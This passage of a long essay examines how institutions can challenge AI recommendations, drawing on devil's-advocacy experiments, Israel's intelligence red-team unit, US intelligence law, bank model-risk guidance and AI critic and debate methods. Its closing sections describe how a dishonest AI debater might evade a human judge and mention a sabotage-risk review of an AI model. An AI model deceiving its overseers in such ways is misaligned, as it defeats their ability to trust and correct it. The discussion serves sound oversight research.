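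The most questionable figure is 0.02, which depends mainly on what share of the region's doses of batch 417 the clinic gave. If the clinic gave half of them, and each case independently had an even chance of coming from there, the probability that exactly 10 of the 12 cases came from the clinic would be 66 × 0.5¹², or about 0.016 (there are 66 ways to choose which 10). This is close to the team's estimate. If the clinic gave 70% of the doses, the probability would be about 0.17, and contamination would still be the most likely explanation, at about 72%. The ministry can look up the clinic's share in its records.

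The clinic may also have an unusually careful nurse who reports every fever, while other clinics report almost none. That would make the pattern more likely under contamination. Dose records wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to phone the other clinics.

The 23% also depends on one of the two explanations being right. An infection spreading through the neighbourhood would put most of the cases at one clinic too. If the team gives that possibility some weight, contamination and faulty storage both become less likely, and the ministry has a third cause to test for.

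### Recording the objection, the reply and the resolution

A red team can win an argument in a meeting without anything changing afterwards. The ministry therefore keeps a written record of each objection, the reply, and the decision-maker's conclusion. The official who submitted the system's recommendation gives the reply, because a person has to take responsibility for the recommendation.

| Objection (invented) | Reply | Resolution |
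|---|---|---|
| Ten of the 12 cases come from one clinic, which is unlikely if the whole batch was contaminated. | The clinic is the largest in the region and may have given most of the doses. | Open. Staff will find the clinic's share of doses by tomorrow. The ministry will destroy nothing before then. |
| The system searched only for illness within a day of vaccination, so the timing is no evidence against an infection. | Correct. | Accepted. Doctors will test the patients for infections common in the area. |
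| Parents may stop vaccinating their children if they hear that the batch was contaminated. | The public needs to know if the vaccine is unsafe. | Rejected as a reason to keep the batch. Accepted as a reason to wait for the laboratory results before announcing a cause. |

The decision-maker needs to be able to mark an objection "open", with a deadline and someone responsible for it. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept or reject objections that nobody has investigated. The resolution should also state what happens to the recommendation, because "noted" leaves that unclear.

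### Does organised disagreement improve group decisions?

Management researchers have tested devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry since the 1970s, mostly by giving people a business case and asking them to recommend a strategy. Some studies compare these methods with what researchers call the expert approach. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes this as basing decisions on analyses and proposals by staff experts. The expert approach is probably the closest human parallel to accepting an AI recommendation. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, while the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear.

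In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups that used either form of organised disagreement made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than groups that simply tried to reach consensus. The consensus groups, however, were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept their group's decision. The designs that forced people to think before accepting AI advice were likewise more useful but less popular.

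Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better work than the average of their members individually, while consensus groups didn't. Organised disagreement seems to help groups use their members' abilities, which would explain the difference.

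The research doesn't show which method is better. In the 1986 experiment, dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite with 25 groups working on a complicated planning task, and the devil's advocacy groups also took longer. A business strategy rarely has a correct answer, so a better decision in these experiments mostly means one that judges rated more highly, which isn't quite the same as catching an error.

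### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that people can fake useful disagreement. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that compared a sincere dissenter with a devil's advocate who made the same arguments.

In the first, people in groups of four used computers to discuss compensation for an injured person. Each participant favoured a low amount. They then read scripted messages that appeared to come from the other three. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced sincere dissent had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons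 for their original view.

In the second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested whether a devil's advocate would be more effective if the group knew the advocate's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. Some groups did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate disagreed with the position they argued, and some knew that the advocate agreed with it. This knowledge made no difference. Only groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones. The result is striking because a devil's advocate who openly believed the argument differed from a sincere dissenter only in having been asked to make it.

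Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A member who really preferred another option did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did.

Nemeth suspects that red teams often lack sincerity too, which is a serious objection to staffing them with whoever is available. But her experiments measured how people thought and how many solutions they proposed, not whether they reached the right answer. The dissenter also had only scripted arguments and couldn't look for new evidence. Finding that 10 of 12 cases come from one clinic weakens the case for contamination just as much whether or not the person who found it believes the faulty-storage explanation. Sincerity probably matters more when the red team has to persuade people with an argument they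 can't check.

An institution can also get some sincere dissent easily by privately asking several experts what they think of the recommendation before it forms the red team, and choosing one who already doubts it. The Church did something like this after it abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant.

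### Analysts tested on competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies adopted ACH without much evidence that it worked. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in the method and had to use it. The other half had no such training and could work as they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that the man belonged to the Conda tribe, the most likely of the four.

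On average, the probabilities given by analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points, while those of the untrained analysts were off by 21 and random numbers would have been off by 33. The difference between the two groups of analysts wasn't statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that ACH does harm, and an experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit. Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

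Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work to find out what they had done.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Named the correct tribe as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
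| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The second row is the most worrying for a red team. ACH has no step for how common each explanation is to begin with, and most of the analysts who followed it left this out. Most also ignored the odd scoring rule they had been taught, which was to count only the evidence against each tribe. Five followed the rule, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Dhami and colleagues think the analysts' own approach was the better one.

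Sixteen of the 25 untrained analysts drew a table of their own, so the experiment compared ACH with fairly orderly work rather than with guesswork. The problem was also very tidy. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests used numerical evidence that analysts could assume was accurate. Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a simple problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is reasonable for the scoring. But all the analysts were given the four possible answers, and ACH might still help a team think of an explanation it had missed, such as the local infection.

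Two simple corrections did improve accuracy. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Mandel and colleagues changed each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each falls by five points. This adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to nine, a total reduction of 61%.

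Most of the gain from averaging came with the first few people, so an institution doesn't need 50 experts for this. Adding a second analyst and then a third each brought a significant improvement, but adding more didn't. Part of the gain is purely statistical, since averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it couldn't do for random numbers.

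This supports independent re-derivation, preferably by two or three people who don't confer. At the ministry, each would give separate probabilities for contamination, faulty storage, infection and any other cause. A clerk could then scale each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, then average them across people.

Dhami and colleagues also recommend considering the opposite, which is better supported than ACH as a remedy for favouring one's own view. They cite an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people became less inclined to dismiss evidence they disliked after imagining how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. A ministry official who dismisses the clinic pattern could ask whether an even spread across 12 clinics would have seemed important, in which case the actual pattern is important too.

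### The premortem and the 30% claim

Many who describe the premortem promise a 30% improvement. The figure comes from *Performing a Project Premortem* by Klein, the psychologist who devised the method. He reports that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and attributes this to a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

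Collins compares this claim with the original study and finds that the study doesn't support the word "correctly". People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the extra reasons could all be poor.

The evidence for the premortem is better, though there is little of it. Collins describes an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and improve the plan. A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They were also better at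 identifying the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. These measures are closer to what an institution wants to know than a count of reasons is.

Other studies have mainly measured confidence. In an experiment by Veinott and colleagues, which Collins also describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) likewise found that a premortem made students less confident in a plan for responding to a security breach. It found no significant difference between people who worked alone and those who worked in groups, but there were only 43 of them. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before.

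A premortem can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. A red team that didn't make the plan has less reason to excuse itself, but the ministry should still require it to pair each possible cause of failure with an action someone could take.

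### Applying these results to AI recommendations

These experiments tested how people react to other people's proposals and opinions, or how they analyze evidence. The advantage of devil's advocacy over the expert approach is the result most likely to apply to AI recommendations, because in that comparison, too, the decision-maker receives a finished proposal from someone who knows the subject.

The findings on sincerity are harder to transfer to AI recommendations. Nemeth's participants already had an opinion, and a devil's advocate led them to defend it. An official who has just received an AI recommendation may not have an opinion yet, and no colleague loses face if the recommendation turns out to be wrong. The official might therefore consider objections more fairly. But an official who has seen the system be right 50 times may defend its recommendation as firmly as a view of their own.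 In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, which did use AI output, showing people arguments against the system's verdict did not change their accuracy.

An accurate AI system also makes adversarial analysis riskier than it was in the business cases. Suppose 95 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. A red team gets the ministry to overturn three of the five wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones, or nearly five. The ministry would have made fewer mistakes by accepting everything. The red team could still be worth having if accepting a bad recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one, or if the ministry sends it only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong.

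## Who should review, and what authority do they need?

Good reviewers know the subject, don't gain from a particular answer, and can see the original records instead of a summary. They also need some authority, or a decision-maker can record their objection and proceed anyway. Intelligence agencies and banks have run standing review bodies for decades. Their experience makes a fair case for letting reviewers delay an irreversible step and demand a written answer by a fixed date. The case for giving reviewers a veto is weaker.

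### Why an institution should distrust its overseers

Laux, who wants institutions to build in distrust of their own overseers, divides overseers by whether they act before or after the decision. A first-degree overseer takes part in the decision and could change the result, like a doctor weighing a diagnostic suggestion or a judge reading a risk score. A second-degree overseer can only correct a decision afterwards, for example through an audit, an appeal or the human intervention that European data protection law lets people demand. Meta has both kinds, with content moderators who decide whether some posts come down and an Oversight Board that hears appeals.

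Both kinds of overseer can fail through incompetence or bad incentives. Some have too little time to form their own view, and some get bored. An auditor who hopes an AI company will hire them again has a reason to be lenient. Laux proposes six remedies from theories of democracy. The remedies share the idea that people can more safely trust a government whose constitution assumes officials may be incompetent or corrupt.

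| Remedy | What it involves | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | A written case for the oversight arrangement, with tests of how well overseers perform | People may disagree about what a good result is, especially on fairness |
| Fixed terms | Auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client | New auditors know less |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can become polarised or amplify their members' mistakes |
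| Limited powers | Several bodies check one another | Power may pass to a less capable body |
| Appeals and liability | People can challenge a decision, and negligent overseers may have to pay | Challengers need to know how the overseers failed |
| Transparency | The institution publishes how oversight works, whether the overseers use AI, and their test results | Laypeople have to be able to follow it |

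Laux expects the remedies to improve incentives wherever they apply. He is less sure about competence, which fixed terms may reduce. His argument is theoretical, so it can't show whether institutions that adopt the remedies catch more errors.

It also says little about overseers who are competent and well motivated but have no influence. Laux defines first-degree overseers as people who can affect the result, which largely excludes them. The history of a unit in Israeli military intelligence suggests that this problem deserves more attention.

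### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Aman, the Israeli military intelligence directorate, had rated an attack "low probability" up to the day it came. Israel responded by creating a unit inside Aman to argue against the directorate's assessments. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "on the contrary".

Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes a unit with considerable standing that criticised the work of Aman's research division. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and their papers went directly to the head of Aman and all major decision-makers. The unit also wrote about drastic changes that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo criticising their own department, but analysts seldom did, perhaps because the official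 assessment already reflected their views. Kuperwasser had run the research division for five years, so he knew the arrangement well but had some reason to present it favourably.

By October 2023 the unit was much weaker. Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, reports in *7 October* that it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and was no longer relevant. Accounts of its remaining staff differ. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, count one civilian and a few reservists. All Israel News' *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* reports two officers, who could challenge only the research division's assessments.

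The head of the unit still warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He pointed to progress in talks between Israel and Saudi Arabia and to signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he made the argument four times:

- on 21 September, in a note to senior military and political decision-makers;
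- on 26 September, in a second note to them;
- the same day, in a speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment;
- on 27 September, at a weekly debate in front of the head of Aman.

Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed more than a thousand people.

This account comes from a television report that quotes a letter the officer wrote in December, after events had proved him right. Hanauer and Connell give the same dates, but they rely on the same report, so they don't corroborate it. The warning also seems to have been fairly general. As reported, it was based on Hamas's political motives rather than the detailed attack plan Israel had intercepted in 2022.

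Others in Aman knew about the plan. Hanauer and Connell quote an email from a non-commissioned officer in the signals intelligence unit, who warned that Hamas had already practised it. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." If the devil's advocates could challenge only the research division, they had no authority to take up the warning. Bar describes a junior expert who translated the plan, listed the signs that would show Hamas was about to carry it out, and kept asking for a meeting. On 28 September her superiors agreed to hold one "after the holidays", but Hamas attacked before it took place.

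A larger unit with a more senior commander might not have prevented the disaster. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff would have persuaded leaders who were so sure that Hamas wanted quiet. Rank did not guarantee a hearing either. In March 2023 Aman issued an unusual update warning that war had become more likely, but Bar reports that politicians blocked Aman's leaders from briefing the security cabinet on it.

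The unit could reach decision-makers, but none of these accounts mentions a rule requiring anyone to answer it. In the early hours of 7 October, the head of the armed forces, General Herzi Halevi, did order a review that challenged the prevailing view of Hamas. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader about Gaza.

Aman has since expanded the unit, extended its authority to the whole directorate and raised its head to brigadier general, according to All Israel News. These changes may not have affected how commanders treat dissent. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability* reports that dozens of serving reservists have complained to the state comptroller that Aman still silences dissent.

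### Two duties in American intelligence law

The United States made alternative analysis a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct "red-team analysis" of the information and conclusions in their products, but only "as appropriate". The section doesn't specify which products need it, who should do it, or whether anyone must respond to the results.

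Section 1019 creates a separate review of analytic integrity. The director must assign someone to ensure that finished products are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and competently argued. That person may not help produce any of the products, and must regularly review a selection of them in detail. Tucker, who wrote *The Cultural Revolution in Intelligence* (2008), was an early holder of the post. She was a history professor and returned to her university afterwards.

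A red team under section 1017 can change a conclusion before anyone relies on it. An integrity review usually comes too late for that, but it can find repeated faults. A reviewer who reads 50 finished reports can notice that analysts rarely say what would change their minds, a pattern that someone attacking a single report could not see. An institution that uses AI recommendations would benefit from both, and should probably assign them to different people, because someone who attacked a recommendation last month may be reluctant to report that the attack was poor.

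It is risky to make everyone responsible for challenging recommendations without assigning the job to anyone in particular. American intelligence once had a senior officer for warning of unexpected events. Hanauer and Connell report that the director abolished the post in 2011, arguing that all analysts were responsible for warning in their own areas, yet analysts get little or no training in it.

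### Effective challenge in banks

Banking supervisors give the fullest account of what a reviewer needs. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risk that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty or misused model. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who could get the model changed. It depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Laux's two causes of failure match incentives and competence.

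The supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and similarly says that the people who carry it out need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Here the wording shifts from incentives to independence, which is slightly narrower because a reviewer can sit in a separate department and still know that colleagues who delay profitable models don't get promoted. The new text mentions incentives elsewhere, as a possible conflict between the people who build models and the people who validate them.

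The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. They had already written this general position on guidance into their rules in 2021. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. A bank therefore has detailed guidance on challenging a model that estimates default risk, but not on challenging a language model that reads the same file and recommends refusing the loan. The supervisors leave the controls for such tools to the bank's own risk management. In April the OCC's *Model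 Risk Management* (2026) announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Supervisors can reasonably choose not to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months. But the three conditions concern the reviewer, so they don't depend on how the model works. A bank can apply them to a language model's recommendations today without waiting for its supervisor.

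Effective challenge also applies mostly to models, so a bank still has to review important recommendations one by one. The Federal Reserve points out that an accurate model can create high risk if people misuse it.

### Outside reviewers of AI developers

Some AI developers now let outsiders publish criticism of their safety arguments. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and published its findings, which agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Although METR reviewed a developer's argument about a model rather than a recommendation from an AI system, publishing the disagreement would still suit many institutions, because it lets others judge whether the developer has an answer. However, Anthropic chose its reviewer, and the model had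 already been on sale for months.

### How the review bodies compare

The table compares these bodies on the conditions that matter most. For the Israeli unit, it uses Kuperwasser's description of the unit before its decline.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Access | Power to delay or block | Duty to reply to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli devil's advocate unit | Experienced officers | Part of the directorate it criticised | Direct line to major decision-makers | None described | None described |
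| US red-team analysis, section 1017 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None | None |
| US integrity review, section 1019 | Not specified | May not help produce any particular product | Finished products | None | None, though Congress receives the findings |
| Effective challenge in banks | Enough to criticise the model | Enough to stay objective | Outside vendors may withhold code and data | Enough influence to bring about change | None, though the guidance suggests recording responses |
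| METR's review of Anthropic's report | Specialists in testing AI | Outside the developer, which chose it | Depends on the developer | None | None |

The last two columns are the emptiest. Only the banking guidance, which banks don't have to follow, recommends reviewers who can bring about change.

### What independence is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong recommendations, and an objection from either is enough to stop a recommendation. If their misses are independent, only 9% of wrong recommendations (0.3 × 0.3) get through. But if both read the same AI-written summary and miss the same errors because the summary hides them, 30% still get through. Similarly, one misleading resemblance can fool both officers who check a face match.

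Most pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the summary leaves out the facts that would expose 20% of the errors, so that neither reviewer can catch those. Each still misses 30% overall, which means missing 12.5% of the remaining errors (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3). If their misses on the remaining errors are independent, the two together miss:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125

The second reviewer reduces the share of errors missed from 30% to about 21%. A third who reads the same summary would reduce it to just over 20%, and no number of further readers could bring it below 20%. Having one of the original two work from the records would help much more. If that person also misses 30% of errors, but independently of what the summary hides, the pair misses 9%.

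Reviewers can have different managers and no stake in the result but still lack independence if they began with the same summary, which an organisation chart doesn't show. The Federal Reserve raises a similar concern about models that share assumptions, data or methods, because one fault can then affect several models at once.

The benefit also depends on what happens when a reviewer objects. The next table assumes independent reviewers who each miss 30% of wrong recommendations and object to 10% of sound ones.

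| Rule | Wrong recommendations that get through | Sound recommendations stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, either can stop it | 9% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 51% | 1% |
| Three reviewers, the majority decides | 22% | 3% |

An institution that adds a second reviewer but acts only when both object will catch fewer errors than it would with one reviewer. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches avoids this, because either person can block a match. Laux would add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements. In this example, requiring a majority of three to object blocks far fewer sound recommendations than letting either of two reviewers block one alone, but it lets through more than twice as many wrong ones.

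### Permanent or rotating, inside or outside

A permanent unit can keep records, learn where a system tends to fail, and build the relationships that get its papers read. Rotating reviewers are less likely to become friends with the people they criticise or to repeat last year's objections, but they may leave just as they become useful.

*Intelligence Supervision*, published by the Tel Aviv research institute INSS, reviews a history of the Israeli unit. Three authors with experience in the field wrote the history with access to Aman's internal documents. They found that the unit was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the unit's head. The permanent unit therefore drew its standing from the system it was supposed to challenge. Confrontation could also damage its relations with analysts and leave it out of the discussions where they formed their views. The authors recommend combining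 confrontation with dialogue. That is probably right for a permanent unit, although critics who depend on being liked may soften their criticism.

A mix of permanent staff and rotating experts seems better for reviewing AI recommendations. A small permanent office could hold the records, choose the cases and make sure objections get answers. Experts serving overlapping terms of two or three years could do most of the arguing against recommendations. Rotation also gives the institution more people to choose from when it looks for someone who really doubts a recommendation, and experiments suggest that sincere dissenters make people think more broadly than assigned ones do.

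Reviewers inside the organisation know what the records mean and hear about problems early. Outside reviewers have less to fear from the decision-maker, but they may not get the records. After the 1973 war, the official inquiry recommended that Israel's prime minister appoint an adviser to oversee all three intelligence agencies. Kuperwasser recounts that the agencies opposed this and indicated that they would paralyse and isolate anyone who took the job. Prime ministers didn't want a go-between either, and the few attempts to appoint one soon ended.

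Outsiders can also become dependent on the people they review. Laux's fixed terms are meant to stop auditors from softening their findings to win the next contract. It would also help if someone other than the team that runs the AI system chose and paid the reviewer.

Reviewers from another department are usually the practical choice, as long as they can open the original records. Outside reviewers are worth the extra trouble when the whole institution has a stake in the answer, such as when it has just spent a large sum on the system.

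### Advice, delay or veto

If reviewers can only advise, the decision-maker stays clearly responsible and reviewers can't stop the work. But decision-makers can ignore advice without consequences for themselves until something goes wrong. A veto prevents this, but reviewers who hold one in effect share the decision, so someone has to review them too. People may blame them for approving a harmful proposal but seldom for blocking a harmless one, so they have a reason to block too much. Managers, however, have a reason to appoint reviewers who rarely object.

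When a system is usually right, reviewers can cause more mistakes than they prevent, as in the earlier red team example. If the system is again 95% accurate, two independent reviewers who can each stop a recommendation would stop, on average, four or five wrong ones and about 18 right ones in every 100. This tradeoff is poor in many settings if stopping a recommendation means rejecting it, but it may be very good if stopping means holding the recommendation for a day while someone checks a record.

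This favours a time-limited power to delay only those steps that the institution can't easily undo. Even a short delay sometimes does too much harm, for example when a hospital has to treat a patient at once. The Federal Reserve accepts that, in urgent cases, a bank may have to use a model before validating it. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider extra controls, such as limits on the model's use. A hospital could similarly act on an urgent recommendation and have reviewers examine it the same day, while there is still time to change the treatment.

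The power to delay doesn't help when the mistake is to do nothing. In September 2023, Israel's leaders believed that Hamas wanted quiet and left their forces where they were, so a reviewer would have had no step to block. Delay was part of the failure, as the meeting planned for after the holidays shows. AI systems can make the same kind of mistake by recommending that a doctor send a patient home or that an inspector skip a factory, so reviewers of such recommendations need the power to force a decision.

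A duty to reply gives them some of that power. The decision-maker would have to answer a serious objection in writing by a fixed date, say what they will do about it, and name the evidence that would change their mind. If they missed the date, the objection would go to their superior. None of the bodies compared above has such a rule, so there is no direct evidence that it works. Busy officials may sign replies drafted by a subordinate or a language model. Even so, giving a bad reason in writing is harder than saying nothing, and a written reply leaves a record with the official's name on it.

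The duty to justify would soon become meaningless if reviewers objected to everything. Suppose that one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that a review unit objects to 90% of the wrong ones but also to 80% of the right ones. An objection then raises the probability that a recommendation is wrong from 5% to only about 5.6%, and a sensible official would stop reading the objections. If the unit objected to just 10% of the right ones, an objection would raise the probability to about 32%. When a devil's advocate must always argue the other side, the fact that they object doesn't change the probability at all. Reviewers should therefore be free to report that they looked hard and found nothing serious, and should mark the few objections that require a reply.

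Even a good objection will often leave the decision-maker unconvinced, as Hanauer and Connell suspect would have happened in Israel. The reply should also include the easiest precaution that would make sense if the objection were right. A commander who thinks a warning has only a 5% chance of being correct can reasonably reject it as a forecast and still put the guards on alert. Hanauer and Connell quote the commander of one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October, who said an hour's warning would have been enough to close the roads, alert the local security squads and have his soldiers outside and equipped.

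## Can AI critics and AI debates help human reviewers?

Expert reviewers are scarce, so an institution might use AI systems to raise some of the objections. A critic model lists possible flaws in a recommendation for a person to check. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Both designs have helped people in experiments, but the gains from debate are modest, and critic models also report flaws that don't exist.

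### How a critic model works

Review with a critic model has four steps.

1. An AI system submits its recommendation with the supporting material.
2. The critic reads both and writes specific objections, such as "this function fails if the customer has no address".
3. A person checks each objection against the original material and discards the false ones.
4. The person decides whether the remaining objections should change the result.

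In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback on critiques to train language models as critics that point out problems in code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless.

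The critics also invented bugs, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false objections, so an institution that skips step three to save time loses most of what its staff add.

It is unclear whether AI critics will keep up as the systems they criticise improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also produced answers that were harder to criticise.

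### How debate is meant to work

When a critic model raises objections, the reviewer has to work out alone whether each one is sound. In a debate, a second AI system can respond to them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

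*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI system writes the change and a second attacks it, claiming that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function to show that it doesn't. The second disputes one step of the trace, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the organisation runs a different version. A person can look up the version and settle the argument without reading the rest of the code.

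Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. If every claim rests on ten smaller claims and the debaters go down six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only the one the debate reaches.

The case for debate is that a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. A dishonest debater must be ready to defend any claim the opponent picks, while the honest one needs to find only one that is false. This depends on several assumptions:

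- the honest debater can find the false claim;
- the dispute breaks down into claims small enough for the judge to check;
- the judge gets those small claims right, however the debaters present them;
- the debaters are about equally capable, see the same evidence, and gain by exposing each other rather than by cooperating.

A dishonest debater might also use a vague term and decide what it means only after hearing the objection. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a remedy called cross-examination, in which a debater can erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask it whether a claim is true. The answer then counts in the main debate. An opponent that can't see why the question matters will struggle to tailor its answer.

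A little evidence suggests that AI systems are more persuasive when they argue for views they have already expressed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), AI judges were more often persuaded by debaters whose assigned position matched the model's earlier view. But the questions had no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that debaters are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer.

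### Early experiments

The first tests of debate used reading comprehension. The judge had to answer a question about a long passage but couldn't read all of it, and the debaters quoted from it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates outperformed consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that this result held with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

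In 2024, with better language models available, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage being debated, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. The same year, Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

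Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters finding the right quotation, rather than from the judge reasoning better. Finding the right quotation would still help institutions such as the Los Angeles court, whose staff don't have time to read most of each file.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

People who review real recommendations often already have opinions about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, for example about how well homemade masks work. Each participant answered, questioned either two debaters or one consultant for three rounds, and then answered again. The debaters and consultant were all GPT-4o with access to reference sources. The consultant argued for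 the right answer about half the time.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. People with mainstream views were 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and not statistically significant.

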